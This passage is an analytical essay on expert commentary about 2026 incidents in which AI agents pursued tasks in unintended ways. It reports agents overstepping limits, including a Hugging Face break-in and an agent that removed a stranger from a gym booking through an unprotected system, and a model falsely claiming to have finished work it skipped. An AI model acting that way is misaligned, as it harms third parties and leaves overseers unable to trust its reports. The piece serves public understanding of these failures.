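In August 2026, the news agency Anadolu asked two outside academics about the summer's incidents. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the incidents illustrate an alignment problem, in which an AI achieves the objective it was given in a way its operator didn't intend. But he warned against treating every such case as "rogue AI", and said the science-fiction scenario of machines escaping human control hasn't happened. He was also sceptical of how companies describe their own incidents, and said OpenAI has always had an interest in hyping its systems' abilities because hype attracts investment and could help the company shape regulation in its favour.

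Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks there have been too many incidents to dismiss as publicity. He said that similar behaviour appeared in other evaluations, including those of the UK's AISI, after some people had suspected that the Hugging Face break-in was a marketing stunt. He compares agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person didn't want. He says agents misread the context and act on the understanding they have, and he doesn't think they are malicious.

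Both men describe agents that pursue a task in unintended ways, and neither attributes a hidden plan to them. They differ over how much to discount the companies' accounts, and Schneier has the better argument. AISI isn't selling a model, and neither are most of the people who complain about their coding tools on GitHub. Commercial interest can also lead companies to understate problems. A break-in may advertise how capable a model is, but a model that claims to have finished work it skipped is a worse product. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's published assessments understate that kind of problem, and he names commercial incentives as one possible reason. A reader who discounts every company report as hype could underestimate the failures that are least useful as publicity.

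Thickstun's caution applies better to some individual cases, including one that Schneier relies on. Schneier told Anadolu that the gym booking was "a perfect example" of the genie problem, and *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) presented it as his hypothetical come true. Some of his readers objected that the story came from a man with a financial interest in AI. Schneier concluded from the incident that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything. Even if Bird's account is entirely accurate, one agent finding an unprotected booking system is far too little evidence for that. According to the agent, the system didn't check cancellations at all, so anyone who sent the same request could have removed the stranger from the list.
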